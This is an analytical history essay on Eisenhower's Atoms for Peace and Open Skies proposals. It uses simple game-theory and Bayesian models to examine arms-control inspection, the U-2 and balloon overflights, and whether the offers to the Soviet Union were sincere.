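Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, an agreement can keep the first state honest if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

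The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. On the left, S is the largest reward that the monitoring state could afford to offer for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the new weapons succeed and become visible, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. Solving for τ gives the lowest adequate level of inspection:

τ(min) = [(λG − k) / S − λ] / (1 − λ)

With the invented values S = 3, G = 10, k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the monitoring state needs at least a 38 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If the other state could arm faster, raising λ to 0.3, the required chance would rise to 76 percent.

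The second requirement sets an upper limit. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and the more it is tempted to start one. Above some level, τ(max), the two states could together expect more from breaking the agreement than peace has to offer them, and no way of sharing the benefits would keep both honest. They can reach an agreement based on inspection only if

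τ(min) ≤ τ(max)

If the fast-arming state in the example could safely allow inspection only up to 50 percent, no level of inspection would work. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the state could safely allow any level. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The idea fits cases far from the Cold War. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty resisted international inspection because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not knowing. The minister in charge worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had no such weapons by then, and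 Saddam feared that the inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is hiding a weapon or a weakness, and Western negotiators seem to have made the same mistake about Khrushchev in 1955.

### The condition applied to 1955

Open Skies does not fit the model well because it contained no arms limit for the flights to check. In the model, the monitored state accepts inspection in return for a better settlement, which is possible because both sides spend less on arms. Eisenhower offered no such saving at first. Khrushchev complained that the plan left armaments untouched. In the model's terms, he was claiming that the saving, S, was close to zero, in which case even a small loss of security would outweigh it.

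Eisenhower called the plan a beginning and promised reductions once inspection had proved effective. But flights were poorly suited to preparing for nuclear disarmament because they could not find hidden bombs. A limit on bombers would have been much easier to check from the air, but the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the location of the few aircraft it relied on to retaliate. Probably no level of aerial inspection could have verified arms reductions without exposing the Soviet retaliatory force.

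The trade-off was milder for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites that inspectors visit, and severe where the government controls the news and the army runs the factories. But American openness could not make the plan work. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect each other, a severe trade-off for either one prevents a deal.

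American officials recognized this problem when their own secrets were at risk. In a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA found that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The CIA recommended limiting inspections, although it thought only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. Aerial inspection suited the United States better because it had little left to hide from overhead cameras.

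The model probably understates the Soviet case in one respect. Coe and Vaynman assume that the two states know everything relevant about each other except whether one of them is secretly arming. But in 1955 Washington was unsure how strong the Soviet Union was, and that uncertainty helped protect the weaker country. The flights would have removed it within months, even if the Soviet Union never cheated.

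### The flights that Washington made without permission

In late 1954, more than six months before he asked Khrushchev for permission to photograph the Soviet Union, Eisenhower approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet defences. On 27 December 1955 he authorised Project Genetrix, which sent balloons with cameras across the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China. American crews had been testing the equipment that year at Lowry Air Force Base in Colorado.

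Between 10 January and 6 February 1956, American crews launched 512 camera balloons from Norway, Scotland, West Germany and Turkey. They recovered 54, of which 31 had usable photographs. Many of the others came down on Soviet territory or were shot down by Soviet fighter pilots, who learned to attack at sunrise, after the gas had cooled overnight and the balloons had sunk within range. Washington said the balloons were part of a worldwide weather survey. But Soviet engineers had the cameras, and they later used the film in the probe that took the first pictures of the far side of the Moon.

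The U-2 flights began on 4 July 1956. The CIA expected the plane to pass almost unseen, but Soviet radar tracked it from early that morning. Khrushchev spent part of the day at the American embassy's holiday reception, where he hid his anger and toasted Eisenhower's health. According to his son, he was reluctant to complain because he imagined the Americans laughing at Soviet helplessness, but his government sent a protest note to show that it had detected the plane. Eisenhower then forbade further flights without his personal permission. The CIA made further flights in each of the next three years.

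Moscow's view of Open Skies did not follow these events closely:

| Date | American reconnaissance | Soviet position on Open Skies |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 1955 | U-2 in secret development | Khrushchev refuses in private; Bulganin says in public that photography would achieve little |
| November 1955 | Genetrix almost ready | Molotov would consider flights in the final stage of disarmament |
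| January to March 1956 | 512 balloons cross the Soviet bloc | Bulganin no longer insists on the final stage; a Soviet plan allows for photography at some unspecified stage |
| Summer 1956 | First U-2 flights | Gromyko calls the proposed flights "notorious" and says they have nothing to do with disarmament |

The secret programmes cannot explain the original refusal. Khrushchev had decided by the evening of the speech, and nothing he said at Geneva suggests that he knew about the U-2. He knew that American aircraft probed the Soviet frontier, though, since Soviet forces had been shooting them down. The balloons do not seem to have hardened the Soviet position either, because it softened slightly in the weeks during and after the launches.

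Gromyko's statement in the summer is more suggestive. But the magazine, which did not mention the U-2, attributed his tone to the Soviet delegates' fury that the United States, Britain and France had just dropped the ceiling of 1.5 million men from their joint disarmament plan. Later in 1956 the Soviet government proposed aerial photography within a limited zone in Europe, which it would hardly have done if the U-2 had ended its interest in the idea.

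The overflights probably damaged Khrushchev's trust in Eisenhower more than they damaged the Open Skies plan itself. At Geneva, Khrushchev had thought the president sincere. According to his son Sergei, the conference had given Khrushchev hope of a gradual move towards peaceful coexistence, but the first U-2 flight stunned him and influenced Soviet policy for years. Khrushchev saw the flight as a hostile act, and Eisenhower himself recognised that the United States would treat a similar Soviet flight as an attack.

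Both governments kept quiet about the U-2 flights in public. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains that Moscow had no proof of where the planes came from, and that a public complaint would have revealed its inability to shoot them down. That changed on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 and its pilot survived. American officials first claimed that it was a weather plane. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility and said that, without an Open Skies agreement, such flights were necessary for national defence.

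This justification could mean that Eisenhower wanted protection from surprise attack, asked for it openly and turned to spying only after Khrushchev refused. But he had approved the plane before he made the offer, so Khrushchev could reasonably conclude that the Americans had intended to take their photographs whatever he answered, and that at Geneva they had been asking him to make it legal. The evidence here does not show which reading is closer to Eisenhower's thinking, and both could be true. Either way, the Americans wanted the photographs badly enough to risk a serious incident, which is roughly what Khrushchev had told Eisenhower at the buffet.

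### Whether inspection would have served Soviet interests

A leading power that overestimates its rival may build more weapons than it otherwise would, and the rival then faces a larger arsenal. In the mid-1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap", a coming Soviet lead in long-range bombers. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union had only forty intercontinental bombers in 1956, and their figures show no such lead. Photographs of Soviet airfields could have shown Washington that the gap was imaginary, and some of the American bombers might then have seemed unnecessary.

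On this argument, Khrushchev was mistaken about what to keep secret. His refusal of Open Skies made Western governments suspicious, and his later boasts about Soviet missiles gave them another reason to look for themselves. He also gave up the right to photograph the United States from the air, which Eisenhower had offered in exchange, and American planes began photographing the Soviet Union anyway in July 1956.

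The same photographs would have reassured Washington and exposed the Soviet Union. Photographs proving that there were only forty bombers, for example, would also have shown where they were. Whether the Soviet Union gained or lost would have depended on how the United States used the information, and Eisenhower had not promised to build fewer bombers if the photographs were reassuring. A successful first strike would have destroyed the Soviet Union, a far greater loss than the many years of expense that an unnecessary American build-up would have caused.

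The U-2 flights partly tested Khrushchev's fear. Over four years, American pilots photographed a nuclear testing ground, military airfields and the Soviet missile test range, and no attack followed. This is some evidence against his fear, but the 24 missions revealed far less than unlimited flights would have, and the Soviet arsenal was growing meanwhile. Khrushchev also had to decide in 1955, when his side was weakest and he could not know how the Americans would behave.

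Satellites later made consent unnecessary. Both countries had them in the early 1960s, and neither attacked the other's because, according to American Heritage, their leaders decided they had more to gain from watching each other freely than from being surprised. Eisenhower had argued much the same at the buffet. By then, though, the Soviet Union could photograph American territory in return, and it had many more weapons than in 1955. Better satellites also let each country check some arms limits without entering the other. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, after similar negotiations had failed in 1964.

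## Were the offers meant to be accepted?

Eisenhower and his officials knew that both plans favoured the United States, but that does not show whether they wanted Moscow to agree. There is fairly good evidence of what Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to do, but what he wanted it to do is harder to establish. The best guide to his wishes is how each government behaved later, when the other began to accept its terms.

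### The campaign behind the 1953 speech

The White House was planning a speech about the bomb before it had an offer to make. During 1953 the president's staff worked on Operation Candor, a campaign to tell Americans frankly how dangerous the arms race had become. *The Cabinet*, a press report in the CIA's files, describes a plan for seven major policy speeches. Eisenhower would give the first, tentatively in early October, and reveal secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions. The Eisenhower Library holds a Washington Post article about the campaign from 21 September, so newspaper readers knew of it eleven weeks before the UN speech.

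C. D. Jackson, who had worked on psychological warfare under Eisenhower during the Second World War, oversaw the drafting. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of his account, discussion of a major speech on the atomic age had begun before Eisenhower suggested the pool that August. The pool therefore gave the speechwriters something they already needed, which was something hopeful to say after describing what hydrogen bombs could do.

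The publicity continued after the speech. A follow-up plan, also described by the Eisenhower Foundation, called for a public-information campaign through federal agencies, radio, television, films, schools, trade unions, churches and businesses. Song (2023), in Time, treats the speech as part of a larger public relations campaign and shows a bus that the Atomic Energy Commission ran as a travelling exhibit on nuclear power.

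None of this makes the offer a sham. The same follow-up plan proposed an international scientific school in the United States and a larger supply of radioisotopes for other countries. Its planners expected people abroad to trust the programme more if they saw results. But nearly everything in the plan could go ahead without the Soviet Union, so Washington would have considered the campaign a success even if Moscow had never contributed any uranium.

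### The Quantico panel

Open Skies also began with people whose job was political warfare. In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, gathered eleven specialists at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, under the economic historian Walt Rostow. They spent six days before the Geneva summit on "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities", according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation for the research organisation CNA. One of their suggestions was a convention giving aircraft of any nationality the right to fly over any country for peaceful purposes. Eisenhower's later plan covered only two countries but added the exchange of military blueprints.

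Two officials who read the panel's papers that month disliked them for opposite reasons. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, complained that the group was unwilling to offer the Soviet Union anything. He thought it beneath the dignity of the presidency to make proposals "which we know the enemy will reject", and expected such proposals to divide the allies. He also warned that a government which had not worked out its own concessions might be trapped into making worse ones. He advised studying which concessions Washington wanted and which it could safely give in return. A week later Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, attacked the panel as naive. He objected to its view that arms control depended on trust, because he believed no Communist government could be trusted, and he dismissed its hope that Soviet power might recede from eastern Europe.

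Taquey's memorandum shows that at least one official thought some of the ideas were bound to fail, and said so five weeks before Geneva. It is weaker evidence about the panel's intentions. Taquey quoted the panel's stated aim of winning "genuine concessions without sacrifice of deterrent strength", and Corso's complaint would make little sense if the whole list had been a propaganda exercise. The panel seems to have looked for moves that would help the United States whether they were accepted or refused. Jackson, who had left the White House by then, later joined another panel that Rockefeller had encouraged, on the psychological side of American strategy, according to the editors' notes to *Letter From C.D. Jackson to the President's Special Assistant (Rockefeller)*.

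### What Eisenhower expected at Geneva

In February 1955 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms on false Roman promises and were immediately attacked. Although he led the stronger side, he shared the weaker side's fear that an agreement would be the prelude to an attack.

Over breakfast with British leaders on 20 July, the day before his speech, Eisenhower said he could accept mutual overflights. He did not think the United States would lose anything, because the Russians already knew where American installations were. At lunch he asked Marshal Zhukov whether inspection of airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories would be politically possible in the Soviet Union, but did not mention inspecting them from the air. Zhukov said it would be possible and that he agreed in principle.

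McDonnell interprets this omission as a trap, intended to make the Soviets reject a proposal they had already favoured. That is possible, but Eisenhower never explained himself, and he may well have been sounding out an old wartime colleague about inspection in general before naming a method. The secrecy around the proposal is more telling, because presidents usually prepare the other side for an offer they badly want accepted, and Eisenhower surprised the Soviet delegation publicly.

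He had not prepared his own side much better. In Time's *Ike's Proposal*, a collection of press reactions, James Reston of the New York Times pointed out that the plan was illegal under American law and that congressional leaders had apparently not been consulted in any detail. Western delegates told Reston that it had no chance of acceptance. The United States submitted a written outline only on 30 August, and American intelligence agencies were still working on the practical problems a month later. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Report by the IAC Task Force on the President's Proposal for Inspection* (1955), approved in late September, observed that the proposal had set off "a series of expanding problems". If Khrushchev had accepted at the buffet, Washington would have had no working plan to give him. But the agencies did a lot of work after he refused, which a one-day stunt would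 not have required.

Eisenhower is often said to have admitted later that he knew Moscow would refuse Open Skies. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, an article on History.com, repeats the story and adds that he thought a refusal would make the Russians look like the main obstacle to arms control. But the article gives no interview or date, so the remark is poor evidence by itself. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reaches the same conclusion from government records, without relying on the remark. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, he finds that American officials assumed the Soviets would probably refuse because the plan was so one-sided.

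### When an offer pays either way

An expected refusal does not show that the offer was insincere, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Let p be the chance that the rival accepts. Let A be what acceptance is worth to the leader and B what a refusal is worth, both compared with making no offer. The offer is worth making if

pA + (1 − p)B > 0

If A and B are both positive, this holds for any value of p. The White House seems to have expected to gain from Open Skies either way. Acceptance would bring photographs of the Soviet interior and a safer world, and refusal would embarrass Moscow. Eisenhower therefore did not have to guess how Moscow would answer, and we can't infer from his belief that p was low whether A was positive.

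In a sham offer, acceptance would hurt the sender. Write A as −D, where D is the damage. The condition becomes (1 − p)B > pD, or

p < B / (B + D)

Suppose a sender gains one unit from the good publicity of a refusal and loses nine from an agreement it doesn't want. It can then expect to gain from making the offer only while the chance of acceptance is below 10 percent. Once the rival starts to agree, such a sender should add conditions or find a reason to withdraw.

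This provides a better test than drafting papers do, because it shows how a government behaves when it may have to keep its word. It is imperfect, since new facts can also turn a good bargain into a bad one.

A sham offer is safer if it contains a term the rival will certainly refuse, because that keeps p in the arithmetic above close to zero. The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee called such a term a joker in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). In their account, both superpowers proposed plans with broad public appeal that included at least one term the other could not accept. The other side then had to refuse the whole plan, and the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament.

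Baruch's insistence in 1946 that no country could veto punishment for violations is a plausible American example of a joker, since Moscow was almost certain to reject it. The condition also gained the United States little, since punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules were. Baruch seems to have believed in it, but a clause can work as a joker even if its author means it seriously.

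One Soviet example is the disarmament plan of May 1955. According to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American disarmament agency, the plan required all overseas bases to close in 1956 and 1957. American bombers relied on those bases. Bulganin dropped the demand at Geneva in July, which suggests that it was partly a bargaining position. But he added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the forces of smaller powers. West Germany had joined NATO that May, and the alliance was planning a West German army of 500,000. The limit attracted less attention than the demand about bases but was probably just as hard for the West to accept.

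The Chicago Tribune thought that Open Skies as a whole had been "put forward not to be accepted but to be rejected". But the plan does not quite fit the definition of a joker clause, which is one unacceptable term in an otherwise attractive package, because the flights were almost the entire proposal.

### Why historians disagree about sincerity

Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), and Ira Chernus, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002), interpret the 1953 speech chiefly as psychological warfare, meant to manage public fear and keep allies behind a defence policy that relied on nuclear weapons. Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, take Eisenhower's search for a way out of the arms race more seriously in *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989). Rostow, in his own history of Open Skies, describes both the diplomacy that led to the proposal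 and its value as a political victory, though he chaired the Quantico panel and was not a neutral observer. McDonnell lists David Tal and John Lewis Gaddis among the historians who consider the Open Skies offer sincere.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The planning papers can show that the government wanted publicity and Eisenhower's private remarks can show that he feared nuclear war, and both can be true. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states often use arms talks to pursue competitive aims in the name of peace, so holding talks does not prove that relations are becoming more cooperative. McDonnell applies much the same idea to the 1955 offer. He believes that Eisenhower would have stood by it and regarded Soviet acceptance as a triumph, but that he damaged its prospects by staging it for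 a quick propaganda win.

Trachtenberg's more basic objection is that the two governments had no terms in common, however much Eisenhower wanted peace. Eisenhower's defence policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, and hard enough to prevent massive Soviet retaliation. Washington therefore wanted to keep its superiority as long as it could. The Soviets, he argues, would never have accepted an agreement that fixed them in second place, and would have demanded parity before ending the competition. Trachtenberg adds that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in particular treated arms control as public relations. He recommends Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation as the best study of the subject, although Appleby takes the policy much more seriously than he does.

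This argument is persuasive about large cuts in nuclear weapons but less so about smaller steps, such as troop limits or a zone open to inspection, which would have left most of the American lead in place. The two governments discussed several such steps between 1955 and 1957.

### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

The Soviet position had begun to shift the previous autumn. On 30 September 1954 Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that Moscow no longer insisted on an unconditional nuclear ban before anything else, and would negotiate on the basis of a British and French plan for disarmament in stages. In February 1955 Soviet diplomats returned to the old demand, and in March they changed their position again. The five governments in the UN disarmament subcommittee (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada) were meeting in private, with a record to be published later.

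On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted much of what the West had asked for. It agreed to the Western force ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Moscow had previously wanted all five to cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its advantage in numbers. It also accepted a single control organisation and the Western timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, and proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the first stage.

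In the plan, the Soviet government also made the unusual admission that a country could secretly make atomic weapons beyond the reach of any inspector. Western diplomats had long raised this point against a simple ban. Moscow proposed ground control posts to reduce the danger of surprise attack in the meantime, and Bulganin proposed them again at Geneva.

Western delegates were astonished. Jules Moch of France said "the whole thing looks too good to be true", and James Wadsworth, the American delegate, was pleased that the Soviet Union had largely accepted Western ideas. But on 18 May the Western majority adjourned the subcommittee until after the Geneva summit, despite Soviet protests. Clemens and Griffiths suppose that Western governments expected the summit to change the terms of the discussion.

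American policy was already changing. On 26 May, Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed as his disarmament adviser in March, told the National Security Council that the United States should stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He wanted to level off each side's bombers and other means of delivery, with inspectors to warn of an attack. For the first five or ten years, he said, the United States would keep its "great nuclear capability". Levelling off at the existing numbers would have largely frozen both sides' forces. Eisenhower agreed that a ban offered little chance of removing the danger, and worried that if the plan leaked, the Russians would treat it as a minimum and press for more.

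At Geneva, none of the Western leaders mentioned the positions their delegates had defended that spring. When the subcommittee met again, Stassen announced on 6 September that the United States was placing a "reservation" on every disarmament position it had taken before the summit, in effect withdrawing the terms Moscow had just accepted. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the problems of control, citing difficulties the Soviet government had itself raised in May. Moscow's concession that bombs could be hidden had given the United States a reason to abandon the goal of eliminating them.

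In December the General Assembly asked the subcommittee to give priority to Eisenhower's plan for inspection flights and Bulganin's plan for control posts. The Soviet bloc voted against the resolution, which did not mention the proposals of 10 May. Moscow had tried to add a reference to the points the two sides now agreed on.

### Whether the West missed a chance

The American withdrawal looks as if the United States did not want its offer accepted. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues roughly this from declassified American documents. He concludes that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but that the United States did not want one. One of these documents is a June 1955 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to Eisenhower about Stassen's plan. The Reagan administration refused to release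 much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989.

Evangelista states his conclusion in terms of game theory. Analysts often describe an arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each government would most like to arm while the other disarms, but would rather that both disarm than that both arm. In Deadlock, at least one government prefers an arms race to mutual disarmament. The difference matters because cooperation can develop in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the value of arming while the other side disarms, R the value of mutual disarmament and P the value of mutual arming. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If a betrayed government goes back to arming for good, keeping an agreement pays when

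R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

which means

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a government keeps its word if it gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Deadlock swaps R and P, which raises the required weight to (5 − 1) / (5 − 3) = 2. No government can value the next round twice as much as the present one, so neither patience nor the threat of retaliation can produce an agreement.

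Evangelista uses the case to criticise two theories of how rivals learn to cooperate. Tit-for-Tat starts with cooperation and then copies the other side's last move. GRIT, or graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, uses a series of conciliatory steps to overcome mistrust. Both assume that the other government would like an agreement if it could be sure of one. Evangelista argues that advocates of Tit-for-Tat treat each government as a single person and overlook domestic pressure to build weapons, and that explanations based on leaders' misperceptions also overlook these domestic politics. In the Eisenhower Library's interview *Mr. Harold Stassen* (1977), Stassen described this problem from inside the administration, recalling that the departments had been deadlocked over disarmament from the start.

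There is a good case, however, that no chance was missed. The two sides had agreed on numbers and timing but not on inspection, which had been the main obstacle since 1946. The West wanted inspectors in place before each stage began and the next stage to wait for their report. Moscow wanted a fixed timetable of one year per stage. It would allow inspectors into only those establishments that fell within their supervisory functions, and it left the punishment of violations to the Security Council, where it had a veto. Bulganin told the Warsaw Pact conference the next day that "it is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control".

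Clemens and Griffiths see a contradiction in the Soviet plan, which admitted that nobody could find hidden bombs but still called for complete nuclear disarmament. Even an American government that wanted an agreement would have had reason to drop that goal if it took the admission seriously. Stassen's review had begun two months before the Soviet proposal, so the change in American policy was not simply a retreat from the proposal. Moscow may have had the summit in mind, since it made its proposal on the day the West invited it to Geneva. The West adjourned the talks within eight days, so nobody learned whether the Soviet Union would have accepted real inspections.

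Evangelista is probably right that Washington did not want the treaty under discussion in 1955, but that does not show it would have refused any treaty. In January 1956 Stassen told the National Security Council that having no disarmament agreement was better than having one that left the Soviet Union closed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He had believed this since his first report. The United States could have preferred a treaty to an arms race if the treaty required openness, but without that condition it was in Deadlock and preferred the arms race. The Soviet Union, whose secrecy was part of its defence, may well have had the opposite preferences.

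### The flights return, 1956 and 1957

On 17 November 1956 the Soviet government accepted part of the American condition by offering to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. The zone would have included the Soviet armies in East Germany and Poland, as well as West Germany, the Low Countries and much of France. Its eastern edge would have been roughly at the Soviet frontier. Moscow could therefore have let Western aircraft photograph an army preparing to attack while keeping its own bomber bases out of sight.

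It was a sensible answer to the exposure Open Skies would bring, but it left out the long-range bombers that most worried American planners. The timing was also terrible, because Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising less than two weeks earlier.

The disarmament subcommittee met in London from 18 March to 6 September 1957. On 30 April the Soviet delegation added another zone, covering eastern Siberia and the western United States. Moscow was now offering to open a large part of its territory, although most of its population, industry and bases lay elsewhere. On 9 May Stassen sent Washington a new policy recommendation. The National Security Council heard his report on 23 May but left the decision to smaller meetings over the next two days, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records.

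Stassen then overreached. On 31 May he gave the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, an informal paper on American thinking before the allies had agreed to it. The British and West German governments were furious, and Washington rebuked him. That May, Dulles told Eisenhower that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, could not rule out German tactical nuclear weapons if the powers failed to reach a disarmament agreement within a few years. Adenauer also feared that a zone drawn along the dividing line would make the partition of Germany look permanent.

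At the end of August the Western governments presented a joint package and said its parts were inseparable. It offered a pause in nuclear tests and a choice of inspection zones, including one in the Arctic. It also tied a longer pause to a cutoff in the production of fissionable material for weapons. According to Trachtenberg, American officials realised that a cutoff would lock in their superiority. The Soviet Union had good reason to reject this condition, and because the West would not separate it from the rest of the package, the condition worked much like a joker clause.

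Moscow did not try to bargain over the package. Zorin attacked the Western position before the package was formally presented, and the Soviet Union refused to return to the subcommittee. Soviet engineers had just tested an intercontinental missile, and in October they launched the first satellite. These successes gave Khrushchev less reason to accept an inferior position.

| Date | Step towards the other side | Response |
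|---|---|---|
| May 1955 | Moscow accepts Western force ceilings and a single control organisation | West adjourns the talks; Washington reserves its earlier positions in September |
| October 1955 | Washington accepts Soviet ground posts and offers to open its bases abroad | Moscow still refuses the flights |
| November 1956 to April 1957 | Moscow accepts flights over parts of Europe, Siberia and the United States | West offers other zones in a package with a production cutoff |
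| August 1957 | West offers a choice of smaller zones and a pause in tests | Moscow rejects the package and leaves the subcommittee |

Both superpowers did badly on the test of how a government reacts when its offer is nearly accepted. Each became more demanding or changed the subject when the other approached its position. The American reservation of September 1955 is the clearest case, because Washington withdrew its own terms, but Moscow's refusal of the revised Open Skies plan a month later is not much better. Both governments could have wanted some kind of agreement but found every proposed version too risky. That would explain the pattern without assuming years of bad faith on either side.

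### How Moscow came to join the atomic agency

Atoms for Peace, by contrast, led to an agreement with the Soviet Union. In September 1954, five months after refusing the pool, the Soviet government agreed to continue talks without first requiring a ban on nuclear weapons. In July 1955 it offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material. It helped negotiate the agency's statute in 1956, and a conference of more than eighty countries approved the text unanimously that October. The Soviet Union became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

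According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow's first reaction to the atomic pool was abusive, but publicity made the idea so popular around the world that the Russians felt obliged to accept it after nearly three years. CIA observations from June 1954 lend this some support. The agency noted that Pravda seemed anxious about losing a propaganda battle when it rejected the pool, and that three days later it complained about American newspapers distorting the Soviet position. But Eisenhower also gave Open Skies enormous publicity, and that did not persuade Moscow to open the whole country to American cameras. The terms for the flights had not changed in the ways the atomic agency's had.

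Eisenhower had meant the original pool to draw down both the American and Soviet stockpiles. The most important change was that the agency's statute let each member decide what material to make available, without having to match the others. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, a hundred times the Soviet offer. Contributions this small and voluntary no longer had a freezing effect on the stockpiles.

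The statute also avoided exposing the Soviet weapons program. Agency inspectors would visit projects that the agency assisted, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, and would not enter Soviet or American weapons plants. They would report violations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. As one of the most advanced nuclear countries, the Soviet Union could count on a seat on the agency's board of governors.

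Finally, Washington showed that it would go ahead without Moscow. The CIA thought Pravda had been particularly sensitive to Eisenhower's talk in 1954 of starting the agency "without waiting for anyone". While the pool needed Soviet uranium, the Soviets could block it by refusing, but once the United States was ready to proceed with other countries, refusing would only have left Moscow with no say over the rules and no share of the credit among countries that wanted reactors.

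Together these changes removed most of what had made the offer threatening, but they also removed the grounds for saying it would reduce the arsenals. The agency's statute took effect on 29 July 1957, less than six weeks before the London talks broke up.

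## How a suspicious recipient judges an offer

Soviet leaders judging Eisenhower's original offers had to weigh the terms and guess what the United States intended. They could have doubted the offers for two reasons. A speech is weak evidence of intentions, so a careful listener may remain unconvinced. A hostile listener may also reject a proposal simply because of who made it. Either listener may refuse, but better evidence is less likely to change the hostile listener's mind, because a biased person may explain it away.

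### Why an offer can prove so little

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when an insincere sender can send it as easily as a sincere one. Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people can't credibly reveal private information if others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. The political scientist James Fearon used the same problem in 1995 to explain how rational governments can still end up at war.

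Suppose a Soviet official in 1955 sees a 20 percent chance that the American leader is sincere, meaning that he wants the agreement and would keep it. The official thinks 90 percent of sincere leaders would make such an offer. But so would 80 percent of insincere ones, who want the credit for proposing it and would be worse off if Moscow accepted. These figures are invented, but they make the logic easy to follow. Out of 1,000 imaginary leaders, 200 are sincere and 180 of those make the offer. Another 800 are insincere and 640 of those make it too. Once the official has heard an offer, only these 820 leaders matter, and the chance that this one is sincere is

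180 / (180 + 640) = 0.22

The offer has raised the official's belief from 20 percent to about 22 percent. Bayes' rule gives the general form. If s is the belief beforehand, a the chance that a sincere leader makes the offer and b the chance that an insincere one does, then

new belief = sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

How far belief moves from a given starting point depends on the ratio of a to b, which is only 1.125 here. If only 10 percent of insincere leaders would have done the same thing, belief would have risen to 69 percent. This is why costly signals, which few insincere leaders would send, can persuade when speeches don't.

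Staying silent would have hurt the leader more than speaking helped. In the example, 20 sincere leaders and 160 insincere ones stay silent, so the official's confidence that a silent leader is sincere falls to 11 percent. That may be one reason both superpowers kept producing disarmament plans that hardly anyone on the other side believed.

Repeating the offer doesn't help much either. The official's belief would rise above 50 percent only after twelve such offers, and only if each were independent evidence. A second speech from the same government isn't independent evidence, because whatever made the first worthwhile for an insincere leader probably makes the second worthwhile too.

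A recipient's decision also depends on how much it would gain if the leader is sincere and lose if he is not. Khrushchev told Eisenhower at Geneva that he thought him sincere, but refused anyway. If a recipient sees a 22 percent chance that the leader is sincere, the gain has to be about three and a half times the loss before accepting makes sense. With Open Skies, the Soviets risked losing their ability to retaliate.

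### What public praise does to the signal

A sham offer benefits a leader only if the chance of acceptance, p, is below B / (B + D), where B is the praise that a refusal would bring and D is the damage that acceptance would do. If p is 20 percent, the sham benefits any leader whose D is less than four times B. Suppose that D is spread evenly from 0 to 20 among insincere leaders, and that 90 percent of sincere leaders make the offer however much praise a refusal would bring. The recipient again starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is sincere.

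| Value of the praise (B) | Insincere leaders who make the offer | Belief in sincerity after the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 22% |

The wording of the offer is the same in every row. When an offer earns more praise, more insincere leaders make it, so it becomes weaker evidence of sincerity. By this logic, the films, broadcasts and travelling exhibits that promoted Atoms for Peace made it harder for Moscow to learn anything from the speech. The Soviet leadership might have learned more from a private letter with the same terms, because it would have earned Eisenhower no applause.

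Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the rival to refuse, p falls and an insincere offer becomes less risky. With B at 1, cutting p from 20 to 10 percent raises the share of insincere leaders who make the offer from 20 to 45 percent. A recipient who hears the offer then puts the chance that the leader is sincere at only 33 percent, instead of 53.

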